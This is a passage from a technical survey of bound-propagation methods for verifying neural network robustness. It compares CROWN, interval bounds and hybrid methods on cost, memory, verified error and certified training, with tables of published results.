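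CROWN-LBP adds to LBP one backward pass that starts at the output. In the example, this increases computation by less than 1%, but it can improve the bounds noticeably. Xu and colleagues work through a small ReLU network where intervals and the forward method both give a lower bound of −56. One backward pass with the same bounding lines raises it to −42.

The table gives the cost of each method for the example network.

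| Method | Growth of cost | Multiplications in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Ln² | 3.2 million |
| Intervals | Ln² | 6.3 million |
| CROWN-IBP, lower bounds only | Ln²n_L | 38 million |
| CROWN-IBP, both sides | Ln²n_L | 69 million |
| LBP, both sides | Ln²n₀ | 4.3 billion |
| CROWN, both sides | L²n³ | 6.5 billion |

### Memory

The interval method stores two numbers per neuron. CROWN stores a matrix of coefficients linking every neuron in the layer it is bounding to every neuron in the layer it has reached. Lyu and colleagues give CROWN's memory use as O(max n_k n_v), where n_k and n_v are the sizes of two different layers, counting the input as a layer. In the example, one such matrix has about a million entries and takes 4 megabytes at 4 bytes per entry, while the intervals for a layer take 8 kilobytes.

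Convolutional layers make this much worse because they have many neurons but few weights. Suppose two neighbouring layers each have 32 channels of 32 by 32 values, or 32,768 neurons. A 3-by-3 convolution between them has only 9,216 weights, since it reuses the same weights at every position. But a full coefficient matrix between the two layers has more than a billion entries and takes 4.3 gigabytes, and CROWN needs one for the lower bounds and another for the upper bounds. Lyu and colleagues found that even a small four-layer convolutional network can therefore need more than 12 gigabytes for a single image.

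The hybrids need less memory. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input values, LBP needs 0.4 gigabytes for each coefficient matrix of such a layer, while CROWN-IBP needs 1.3 megabytes for 10 outputs.

Convolutions also slow CROWN down. Graphics processors (GPUs) apply a convolution to data quickly, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain that GPUs have no efficient operation for merging two convolutions, with a layer of slopes between them, into one matrix. The programs available in 2019 either wrote out at least one of the convolutions as a full matrix or used sparse matrices, and both approaches made poor use of the hardware. CROWN-IBP avoids this problem because it starts from a small, fully connected output layer. It carries the few rows of that layer's weight matrix back through each convolution with a transposed convolution, which GPUs already support.

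### Skipping unnecessary work

The formula for CROWN counts a full row of coefficients for every neuron, but much of this work is often unnecessary. Luna, for instance, propagates rows backward only for neurons that remain unstable under interval bounds. If half the hidden neurons were unstable, the count in the example would fall from 6.5 billion to about 3.3 billion.

The saving depends on the network. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable in a normally trained network, which leaves few rows to skip. Interval bounds also get looser with depth, so they tend to miss stable neurons in the later layers, whose rows must be propagated back through the most layers.

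Müller and colleagues' verifier, GPUPoly, can detect stable neurons during the substitution. After each backward step, it inserts the known numerical ranges to get a candidate bound. Once the candidate bounds show that a neuron is stable, GPUPoly can drop that neuron's row.

GPUPoly also skips coefficients that are known to be zero in convolutional networks. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small window of the layer before, and the window grows with each step back. With 3-by-3 filters, it covers 7 by 7 positions after three steps, or about 5% of a 32-by-32 layer. GPUPoly computes this window in advance, packs its coefficients into a small dense matrix, and multiplies only those. The saving shrinks as the window grows to cover the whole layer.

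These savings can be very large. GPUPoly verified a 34-layer residual network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. If the network's layers were fully connected and equal in size, the formula would give more than 10¹⁶ multiplications for each side, far more than a GPU can perform in that time.

### Splitting the data between GPUs

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried to reduce the memory needed on each GPU by adapting two methods used to train large models.

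In one of them, each GPU permanently stores only a share of every weight matrix and assembles the full matrix just before using it. For d layers of width h, an ordinary run on one GPU needs space for about (d + C)h² numbers, where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at the same time. With P GPUs, the peak on each becomes

(d/P + 1 + C)h².

The extra 1 is for the assembled matrix. The coefficient matrices are not split, so each additional GPU saves less memory. With two GPUs and layers at least 4,096 wide, the method reduced peak memory by about 34% for four layers and 39% for eight, without changing the bounds. The formula predicts a saving of at most 20% for four layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the larger measured saving to overheads that the formula omits, such as how the software allocates memory.

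The other method splits the coefficient matrices too, which roughly halved peak memory on a very wide network with one hidden layer. But in deeper networks, its implementation uses interval bounds for some hidden neurons to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. This loosened the bounds by up to 5.6 on networks from the "256×4" family (width × depth) and by up to 792 on a "256×6" network.

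Storing only a share of the weights did not help when α-CROWN ran inside branch and bound, because the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory. The program keeps separate slopes for each subproblem and each quantity it bounds. For the 256×6 network, the weights took 1.5 megabytes, while the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes when the program handled 4,096 subproblems at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore propose splitting the slopes between GPUs next.

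### Why the count does not give the running time

A GPU can perform thousands of multiplications at the same time if none depends on another's result. The rows that CROWN carries back from one layer are independent, so its large matrix products use the GPU well. The interval method needs far fewer multiplications for a single input and may leave much of the GPU idle. The two methods can therefore differ much less in running time than in number of multiplications. On one digit classifier, Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN took about 40 times as long as the interval method on a GPU.

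Processing many problems together uses the hardware better. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of subproblems on a GPU at once. Batching does not reduce the number of multiplications, and it needs more memory. CROWN also has to bound the layers in order, which limits how much of the work can run in parallel.

For small networks, a GPU can be slower than a CPU. LeCates and Wu ran Luna's α-CROWN analysis on collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters, and the average time rose from 1.41 seconds on CPUs to 3.94 seconds on a machine with a GPU, probably because fixed overheads outweighed the faster arithmetic. On image classifiers with 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters, the time fell from 8.37 to 5.25 seconds.

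Running time also depends on the implementation. auto_LiRPA and Luna both use α-CROWN, and their bounds were usually of similar width, but auto_LiRPA took about 1.5 to 4 times as long on the same GPU machines with the same number of gradient steps.

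## Timed tests on networks trained in the ordinary way

The first timed tests of CROWN compared it with its predecessor, Fast-Lin, rather than with interval bound propagation. Zhang and colleagues ran them in 2018 on fully connected networks for two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles).

### ReLU networks in 2018

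Zhang and colleagues reused the trained ReLU networks of Weng and colleagues, along with the same 100 random test images and one random wrong class per image. They measured the certified radius of each correctly classified image against its wrong class, then averaged the radii. Every method ran on a single thread of a 2.0 GHz server processor.

The table gives average results for ℓ∞ perturbations. The attack column gives the size of the smallest perturbation an attack found, which is an upper bound on the true minimum.

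| Network (layers × width) | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Gain | Attack | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.129 | 0.18 s | 0.17 s |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 0.130 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 25% | 0.024 | 19.6 s | 36.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 26% | 0.022 | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

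The gains for the other norms were similar. On the four-layer MNIST network, CROWN's radius was 19% larger than Fast-Lin's for ℓ1 and 21% larger for ℓ2. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it was 26% larger for both. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with the second most likely class and the least likely class as targets, the gains changed by only a few percentage points.

The advantage grows with depth, from under 10% for two-layer networks to 24–28% for the six- and seven-layer networks, probably because better lines in one layer lead to better lines in the next.

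CROWN needs twice as many multiplications as Fast-Lin, and the measured times roughly agree. CROWN took 1.9 times as long as Fast-Lin on the seven-layer network and 2.3 times as long on the four-layer one. The second ratio is somewhat above the "less than 2X" that Zhang and colleagues state. On the two-layer network, CROWN was slightly faster, so at that size details of the code affect the running time more than the number of multiplications does. The largest network had six layers of 2,048 neurons, with more than 10,000 hidden neurons in total, and CROWN took between 49 and 72 seconds per image on it with a random target.

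A gain of 26% is modest compared with the remaining uncertainty. On the seven-layer network, the smallest perturbation an attack found was 13 times as large as CROWN's radius, and the true minimum lies somewhere between the two. If pixel values span a range of 1, CROWN's radius of 0.0017 is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, so its guarantee covers only changes too small for an ordinary image file to store.

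For comparison on small networks, Zhang and colleagues used the solver Reluplex to find the exact minimum distortion, and solved linear programs for every neuron to get the best bound that the triangle around each ReLU allows. Both were orders of magnitude slower than bound propagation. Among the fast methods, CROWN with the adaptive rule and, on two-layer networks, the variant that uses parabolas gave the largest radii. Neither Reluplex nor the linear programs finished in a reasonable time on the large networks, where the gap between CROWN's radii and the distortions found by attacks was widest.

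### Networks with tanh, sigmoid and arctan

Fast-Lin cannot handle curved activation functions, so for these networks Zhang and colleagues could compare CROWN only with its own results on ReLU. They trained a separate network for each function and tuned the training to reach about the same accuracy as the ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10, the sigmoid networks remained much less accurate, and they left them out. The results for ℓ∞ were:

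| Network | | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | Radius | 0.0258 | 0.0118 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 |
| | Time | 1.37 s | 1.78 s | 1.76 s | 1.77 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | Radius | 0.00114 | 0.00055 | – | 0.00055 |
| | Time | 49.3 s | 59.7 s | – | 58.0 s |

Zhang and colleagues put the extra time for curved functions at about 20%. Across the three norms, it was 16% to 25% on CIFAR-10 and 28% to 40% on MNIST. Most of the extra work is the search for tangent points, which grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The matrix products grow much faster, which probably explains why the percentage is lower for the wider and deeper network.

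The MNIST percentages are less certain than the CIFAR-10 ones. The appendix lists the same tanh, sigmoid and arctan results under a four-layer network instead of a three-layer one, so one label must be wrong. Three layers seems more likely, because CROWN took about 3.6 seconds on the four-layer ReLU network, twice as long as on any of the tanh, sigmoid or arctan networks.

The tanh network has less than half the radius of the ReLU network on MNIST. This could mean that the tanh network is more fragile, that CROWN's lines fit tanh less well, or both, so the radii are not a reliable ranking of activation functions. Attacks on the same networks could help separate these explanations, but the published results for the curved functions include none. The experiment does show that one method can certify all four kinds of network in a similar amount of time.

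### Intervals and CROWN on the same network

The main results from 2018 do not include interval bound propagation. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues compared it directly with CROWN on an MNIST classifier trained in the ordinary way, with four convolutional layers, two fully connected hidden layers of 512 neurons and an output layer. They bounded the ten class scores for 100 test images at a range of values of ε and averaged the widths of the resulting intervals. They also measured the average time per image on one NVIDIA TITAN X graphics processor (GPU).

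The table compares these times with the number of multiplications each method needs for upper and lower bounds.

| Method | Time per image | Time relative to intervals | Estimated multiplications relative to intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.006 s | 1 | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.011 s | 1.8 | 11 |
| LBP | 0.027 s | 4.5 | 760 |
| CROWN-LBP | 0.032 s | 5.3 | 770 |
| CROWN | 0.25 s | 42 | 3,300 |

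The last column is calculated from the layer sizes, not measured. The calculation assumes that the convolutions pad the image at its edges, so only their strides shrink it, and that each method carries every coefficient through every layer.

CROWN took about 40 times as long as interval bound propagation, and Lyu and colleagues describe its bounds as several orders of magnitude tighter. LBP, which carries linear functions forward, also gave bounds orders of magnitude tighter than the interval bounds, in about a ninth of CROWN's time. CROWN's adaptive rule is not guaranteed to give tighter bounds than intervals, but this matters little on an ordinarily trained network because the interval bounds are so loose.

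We cannot tell from width alone how many images each method can verify. If the correct class leads by 5 points, an interval bound with a width of 10,000 will not prove that it always scores highest, and a CROWN bound with a width of 10 may not either. Lyu and colleagues reported widths but not verified errors for this network, so their test measures how much tighter the bounds are but not how many more images can be verified.

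*Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* tests a larger network, which has five convolutional layers and a fully connected hidden layer of 512 neurons. The network was trained in the ordinary way to classify CIFAR-10 images, with random flips and crops. Over a wide range of ε, LBP and CROWN-LBP gave bounds 10 to 1,000 times tighter than those from interval bound propagation and CROWN-IBP.

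CROWN-IBP and CROWN-LBP differ only in the ranges they use for the hidden layers, so those ranges must cause the large difference between their bounds. On an ordinarily trained network, CROWN-IBP's ranges are far too wide, and a single backward pass cannot make up for this, so its high speed is of limited value.

### Where CROWN ran out of memory

The supplement has no CROWN result for the larger network. CROWN needed more than the GPU's 12 gigabytes of memory, and on an Intel Xeon processor it took about half an hour per image. At that speed, a single processor would take about seven months to compute bounds for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

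The small four-layer network that also exceeded 12 gigabytes had two convolutional layers with 64 channels each, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. If its convolutions pad the image, the coefficient matrices between the first two layers alone take 8.6 gigabytes, not counting temporary results.

Lyu and colleagues point out that this problem did not appear in earlier tests because those tests used fully connected networks with at most several thousand neurons in each hidden layer. The networks from 2018 fit that description. A matrix of coefficients between two layers of 2,048 neurons takes only 17 megabytes.

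### Why the measured ratio is smaller than the count

On the MNIST classifier, CROWN needs about 3,300 times as many multiplications as interval bound propagation but took only 42 times as long, mostly because it uses the GPU more fully. The estimate above gives about 7.4 million multiplications per image for interval bound propagation and about 24 billion for CROWN. Dividing these by the measured times gives about 1.2 billion multiplications per second for interval bound propagation and 97 billion for CROWN.

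A GPU takes a fixed amount of time to start each operation, which probably accounts for most of the interval method's 6 milliseconds. CROWN-IBP does 11 times as many multiplications in less than twice the time, which also suggests that arithmetic is not the bottleneck for the faster methods.

The 2018 results support this explanation. Those tests ran on a single processor thread, with no idle parallel hardware, and CROWN's time followed the number of multiplications more closely. Going from three to four layers of 1,024 neurons roughly triples that number, and the time for ℓ∞ rose by a factor of 2.6, from 1.37 to 3.57 seconds.

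The ratio of 42 therefore applies to this small network on this hardware, and larger workloads should increase it. With interval bound propagation, a GPU could process many images together in little more time than one. CROWN would gain much less from batching because it already makes better use of the hardware and needs far more memory per image.

Skipping stable neurons can also lower the ratio, but this probably explains little of the difference on ordinarily trained networks, which may have few stable neurons.

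### Newer software

Luna, a tool from LeCates and Wu, offers interval bound propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN. Its published timings cover only α-CROWN, so they do not update the ratio of CROWN's running time to that of interval bound propagation. They do show how fast a current program can run α-CROWN, the most computationally demanding of the three methods.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 verification competition, with 20 gradient steps and a limit of 300 seconds per problem. The most demanding image classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and sorted colour images into 100 classes. With 40 processor cores, Luna returned bounds for 170 of the 200 problems in this set. Auto_LiRPA returned bounds for 100 and ran out of time on every problem with the larger network. On a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, both returned bounds for all 200,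 in an average of 13.3 seconds for Luna and 25.4 seconds for auto_LiRPA. The bounds may have been too loose to prove anything.

Each of Luna's roughly 40 CROWN analyses per problem therefore took about a third of a second on the GPU, including the gradient calculation. In 2021, a single CROWN analysis of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 took half an hour on a processor. The networks and machines differ, so these figures measure progress only roughly, but they show that CROWN is now practical on some convolutional networks with millions of parameters.

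Start-up time distorts the comparison between Luna and auto_LiRPA on small networks. LeCates and Wu measured it separately on networks with one or two layers, where the analysis takes almost no time. Luna took 0.53 seconds in total, while auto_LiRPA took about 4.8 seconds, mostly to load Python and its libraries. On sentence classifiers with 4,000 parameters, full runs on processor cores took 0.47 seconds with Luna and 5.10 seconds with auto_LiRPA, so nearly all of the difference was start-up time.

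On the malware classifiers, Luna took 4.26 seconds and auto_LiRPA took 5.30. If start-up took as long there as in the separate test, the analysis itself took about 3.7 seconds in Luna and 0.5 in auto_LiRPA, which would make auto_LiRPA the faster of the two. The analysis times matter more for a verifier that starts once and then computes thousands of bounds. On the larger image classifiers, start-up is too short to explain Luna's advantage.

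The bounds can also depend on the implementation. On a set of networks that approximate controllers, Luna's average bound was about 10% narrower than auto_LiRPA's. During the gradient steps, Luna keeps the tightest range found so far for each hidden neuron, so a step that improves the output cannot loosen those ranges. LeCates and Wu attribute the difference in quality to this and two other design choices.

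Luna's automated tests also check that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as the interval bounds on every test case. The adaptive rule does not guarantee this for all networks, so the check is evidence only about those cases.

### Euclidean perturbations

CROWN's bounds can be very loose when the perturbation set is an ℓ2 ball. The last step handles the ball exactly, but the bounding lines in each hidden layer have to hold for a whole box of pre-activations.

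Suppose 100 ReLU neurons have pre-activations y₁ to y₁₀₀ that can take any values with ‖y‖₂ ≤ 1, and we want an upper bound on the sum of their outputs. Each pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1], so CROWN's upper line is 0.5y + 0.5. Adding the 100 lines gives

Σ ReLU(yᵢ) ≤ 0.5 Σ yᵢ + 50.

On the ball, Σ yᵢ is at most √100 = 10, so the bound is 55. ReLU(y) equals 0.5y + 0.5|y|, and the sum of the absolute values is also at most 10, so we can replace the constant 50 with 5 and keep the same slopes. The bound then drops to 10, the exact maximum, which is reached when every yᵢ is 0.1.

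*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general method. It keeps the slopes from α-CROWN and computes a better constant for the whole layer. The formula comes from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that can represent products of neurons and therefore the links between them. Verifiers that solve full semidefinite programs take time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of neurons and become impractical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN adds only one adjustable number per layer. The paper proves that the method can tighten the bound for a layer of n neurons by a factor of up to √n. The constant in the example above shrinks by exactly this factor.

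On a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, α-CROWN verified 2.5% of the images. β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, verified 5%, and SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% in an average of 73 seconds per image.

A far simpler method also beat α-CROWN on this network. It multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which limit how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. The product limits how much the scores can change, and this was enough to verify 47.5% of the images in negligible time. But this network was unusual because it had been trained to keep these constants small.

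In the 2018 tests, the Lipschitz method's results depended heavily on the network. On the four-layer MNIST network, it gave an average ℓ2 radius of 0.177, not far below CROWN's 0.228. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it gave 0.0003, while CROWN gave 0.075.

### Keeping the shape of the perturbation set

SDP-CROWN is less effective without such special training. It encloses each layer's pre-activations in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. A weight matrix usually tilts this ellipsoid, and a new aligned ellipsoid around the tilted one can be much too wide in directions where the true set is thin. The problem is worst for matrices that stretch some directions far more than others.

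The affine-image version by Chiu and colleagues, published in 2026, keeps the tilted ellipsoid as an extra constraint. For an ℓ2 ball of inputs, the ellipsoid describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. Treating this constraint exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step, so the method uses a simpler condition that compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the sizes of the other entries in its row. This condition is stricter than necessary, so the bound remains sound but may be looser. In convolutional layers, most matrix entries are zero. With a 3-by-3 filter, for example, each position interacts only with a 5-by-5 window, and the program computes only those entries.

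The table gives the percentage of images that each method verified and the average time per image. No method can verify a higher percentage than the attack limit, because the network misclassified the remaining images or attacks on them succeeded. β-CROWN had a time limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Attack limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
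| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98% | 3% (2.3 s) | 29.5% (109 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2.3 s) | 24% (105 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) |
| MNIST, trained on adversarial examples, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2.5 s) | 2.5% (147 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained on adversarial examples, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 12.5% (122 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) |
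| CIFAR-10, small Lipschitz constants, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (11.1 s) | 6% (139 s) | 63.5% (38.5 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) |

On the ordinarily trained MNIST network, branch and bound raised the verified share from 3% to 29.5% but took almost 50 times as long as α-CROWN alone. The affine-image method reached 69% in about 10 seconds without splitting any neurons. For these perturbation sets, tightening each bound was therefore a better use of time than computing many more loose ones. Adding branch and bound to the affine-image method raised its share to 86.5%, at 27 seconds per image. The Lipschitz method verified no images on any of the first four networks.

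These results are for ℓ2 balls, but Chiu and colleagues describe bound propagation as highly effective for ℓ∞ perturbations. Their comparison also omits interval bound propagation and plain CROWN, so it shows how much accuracy α-CROWN can lose but not how much it gains over either method.

The times in the table can be compared with each other, but not necessarily with those from other papers. SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of images on the last network in both studies, but its average time was 73 seconds in the 2025 study and 38.5 seconds in the 2026 study.

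## Tests on networks trained to have tight interval bounds

On ordinarily trained networks, CROWN's bounds are far tighter than interval bounds. But training with interval bounds can produce weights for which those bounds are almost exact, and on some of these networks, CROWN with its default lines proves much less than the interval method does.

### Training on a worst-case bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network classifies the training images. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. If m_j is the margin between the correct class and rival j, it equals

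loss = ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−m_j)).

The loss is close to zero when every margin is large and positive, and it grows as margins become negative. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound on it over the perturbation set. Since a lower margin means a higher loss, this gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With a single rival class, a margin bound of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a margin bound of −3 gives 3.05. Adversarial training uses the margins at inputs that an attack has found. The resulting loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it does not guarantee that the worst-case loss is low.

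Gowal and colleagues take the margin bounds from intervals and minimise a mixture of two losses:

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the interval bounds).

Two quantities change during training. The radius ε starts at 0, where the intervals have no width and the two losses are equal, and rises slowly to its target. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2. Experiments showed that the gradual increase in ε is necessary. Training at a slightly larger ε than the one used for testing often helps too.

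Training tightens interval bounds because the loss penalises their width. The earlier example with two neurons A = B = x and output A − B has an interval bound of [−2, 2], although the output is always zero. A network with output weights of zero computes the same function, and its interval bound is exact. Training on the interval loss therefore favours the zero weights. It can also produce dead neurons, which do not pass on perturbations.

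Gowal and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on 13 points in a square. For one of the points, they sampled the perturbation set densely to find the outputs that the network could produce. The interval box around these outputs was very loose at first and became tighter during training.

On larger networks, the interval bounds were compared with the results of an exact solver. If the solver did not finish within 10 minutes for an image, a linear program was used instead.

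| Test | Verified error, intervals | Verified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the solver proved only 0.16 percentage points more of the test images robust than interval bound propagation, which needs two matrix products per layer. The difference is large only on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where a tighter method can still prove more.

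Training with interval bounds takes a modest amount of extra time. On a small MNIST network, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with interval bounds and 8.5 with adversarial training. A method that uses the same bounds as Fast-Lin took two minutes, even with random projections to speed it up.

Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes. It misclassified 84.04% of unperturbed test images, compared with 48.84% after ordinary training. Its verified error at ε = 1/255 was 93.87%, so the proofs covered only about 6% of test images. This is still better than a network that always gives the same answer, which would have a verified error of 99.9%.

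### When CROWN gives the looser bounds

In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained networks with intervals and then verified them with CROWN, hoping to prove more than intervals could. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 256 neurons and an output layer. Fashion-MNIST, in the table below, is a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST.

| Test | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Intervals |
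|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 8.90% | 7.05% | 5.83% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 45.37% | 24.17% | 7.37% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 97.77% | 65.26% | 10.68% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 99.98% | 99.57% | 16.76% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 44.64% | 36.85% | 23.49% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 62.94% | 60.83% | 58.75% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 91.44% | 82.68% | 73.34% |

All figures are verified errors, and each row compares bounds on the same network. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval bounds prove that at least 89% of the images are safe, so CROWN's much higher error comes from loose bounds, not from a fragile network. CROWN fails to verify more than half of all test images, even though the interval method can verify them. The gap between the two methods is small for small perturbations and grows quickly with ε.

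Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to CROWN's adaptive rule. Interval training calculates its loss with constant bounding lines, so it fits the weights to those lines only and does nothing to keep the bounds from sloped lines tight. Suppose 50 neurons with range [−1, 1.2] each contribute to a margin with weight 0.1, and all can reach their lowest pre-activation together. The adaptive lines, which have slope 1 here, then give a margin bound 5 lower than the constant lines do.

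If the explanation is right, replacing the adaptive rule with the "tight" rule, which keeps the lower line at 0, should remove the reversal. Theorem 2 of Lyu and colleagues guarantees that it does. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, trained with interval bounds at ε = 8.8/255 and evaluated at 8/255. The table gives the verified error and, in brackets, the average lower bound on the margin.

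| Method | Adaptive rule | Tight rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 70.10% (2.125) | 70.10% (2.125) |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% (−12.0) | 70.01% (2.152) |
| LBP | 100% (−245,860) | 70.05% (2.128) |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% (−151,630) | 69.98% (2.152) |

The paper reports a sample of 100 test images, but an error of 99.99% requires at least 10,000, so the 100 images were probably used only for the average margins.

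With the adaptive rule, CROWN-IBP does much better than the two methods based on LBP, probably because it takes the hidden ranges from intervals. These are tight on this network, so poor lines can loosen the bounds only in the final backward pass. LBP also uses the poor lines to calculate the hidden ranges, and loose ranges in one layer make those in the next even looser. CROWN itself needed too much memory to run on this network, so the direct evidence about it comes from the smaller networks of Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

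The tight rule removes the reversal but improves on interval bounds by at most 0.12 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues attribute the small gain to dead neurons. Every method uses the same exact line for a dead neuron, so linear bounds can help only where neurons are unstable. Most neurons were dead in a network trained with interval bounds, while over 95% were unstable after ordinary training. They counted the dead neurons in a network trained at 2.2/255, not the one in the table, so the link between the count and the small gain is indirect.

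Their experiments with leaky ReLU support the explanation. Leaky ReLU has a small slope, here 0.01, for negative inputs, so a neuron with a negative range still passes on a weak signal. A sloped line follows that signal exactly, unlike a constant line. On a leaky-ReLU network trained with intervals, CROWN-LBP reduced the verified error at 2/255 from 52.02% to 47.26%. At 8/255, the reduction was only 0.6 points.

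Dead neurons also limit what the network can learn, because they output zero and pass no gradient back. Lyu and colleagues therefore designed an activation function that rises like ReLU and then flattens above a point that training can adjust. A neuron can then become insensitive to perturbations while still outputting a useful non-zero value. With this function, interval training reached a verified error of 47.84% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 55.19% for ReLU, both checked with intervals. At 8/255, the error fell from 70.81% to 67.26%. Each training epoch on MNIST took about 9% longer than with ReLU.

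### Training with CROWN-IBP

Interval training has a difficult start. The initial weights give very loose bounds, so the loss on those bounds is a poor guide to better weights, and some training runs never recover. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed using CROWN-IBP for the early stage. They calculate both kinds of margin bound and mix them before inserting them into the loss:

margin bound = (1 − β) · (interval bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound).

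The mixture is still a sound lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound on the worst case.

The network first trains for a few ordinary epochs. During the ramp-up, ε rises from 0 to its target while β falls from 1 to 0, so interval bounds gradually replace CROWN-IBP's bounds. Training then continues at the full ε with interval bounds alone. The weight κ of the ordinary loss either stays at 0 or falls from 1 to 0.5 or 0 during the ramp-up. CROWN-IBP's bounds were much tighter than the interval bounds at the start of the ramp-up, but the average difference was close to zero by the end because the weights had adapted to the intervals.

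Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where earlier training methods based on linear bounds had outperformed those based on interval bounds.

To compare the methods fairly, they also retrained interval networks of the same size with the same code. The table gives the lowest verified error each method reached across three settings of κ.

| Test | Interval training | CROWN-IBP training |
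|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% |

Gowal and colleagues had published errors of 8.21% on MNIST at 0.3 and 55.88% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 for interval training. The CIFAR-10 comparison makes CROWN-IBP training look better than it is, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked their own network with CROWN-IBP bounds, while the 55.88% comes from interval bounds. Checking the interval-trained network with the exact solver lowered its error to 49.98%, which accounts for 5.90 points of the 9.85-point difference. The other 3.95 points are a real gain from training, and an exact check of the newer network might increase that gain.

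CROWN-IBP training also reduces ordinary accuracy less than interval training does. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained with interval bounds reached a verified error of 70% only when they misclassified about 55% of unperturbed images, compared with about 45% for networks trained with CROWN-IBP.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues originally designed CROWN-IBP to make training more stable, and they tested it on 18 architectures for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10. It often helped most on the architectures where interval training did worst. Among ten small MNIST networks at ε = 0.4 with κ = 0, the median verified error was 18.89% with interval training and 18.57% with CROWN-IBP, but the worst error fell from 37.42% to 24.56%. Among eight medium CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, with κ falling from 1 to 0.5, the worst error was 97.93% with interval training and 76.66% with CROWN-IBP. In some settings, CROWN-IBP's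 worst result was better than the best result from interval training. On eight medium MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 with κ = 0, these errors were 8.57% and 10.43%. When they trained each of ten MNIST networks five times with CROWN-IBP, the standard deviation of the verified error was usually 0.3 percentage points or less.

CROWN-IBP training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as interval training. On four GPUs, training the large CIFAR-10 network took about 25 hours instead of 11. Training one MNIST network with three convolutional layers took 3,649 seconds instead of 1,032. If the MNIST runs followed the paper's usual schedule of 100 epochs, the average epoch took 36 seconds instead of 10.

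Epoch times vary around this average because the backward pass runs only during the ramp-up. If the ramp-up lasted 60 epochs, as in the usual schedule, each of those epochs took about five times as long as an epoch of interval bound training. The whole run still takes far less time than training with linear bounds in every layer. The method with Fast-Lin's bounds took almost 45 hours on the same network.

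### Loss fusion

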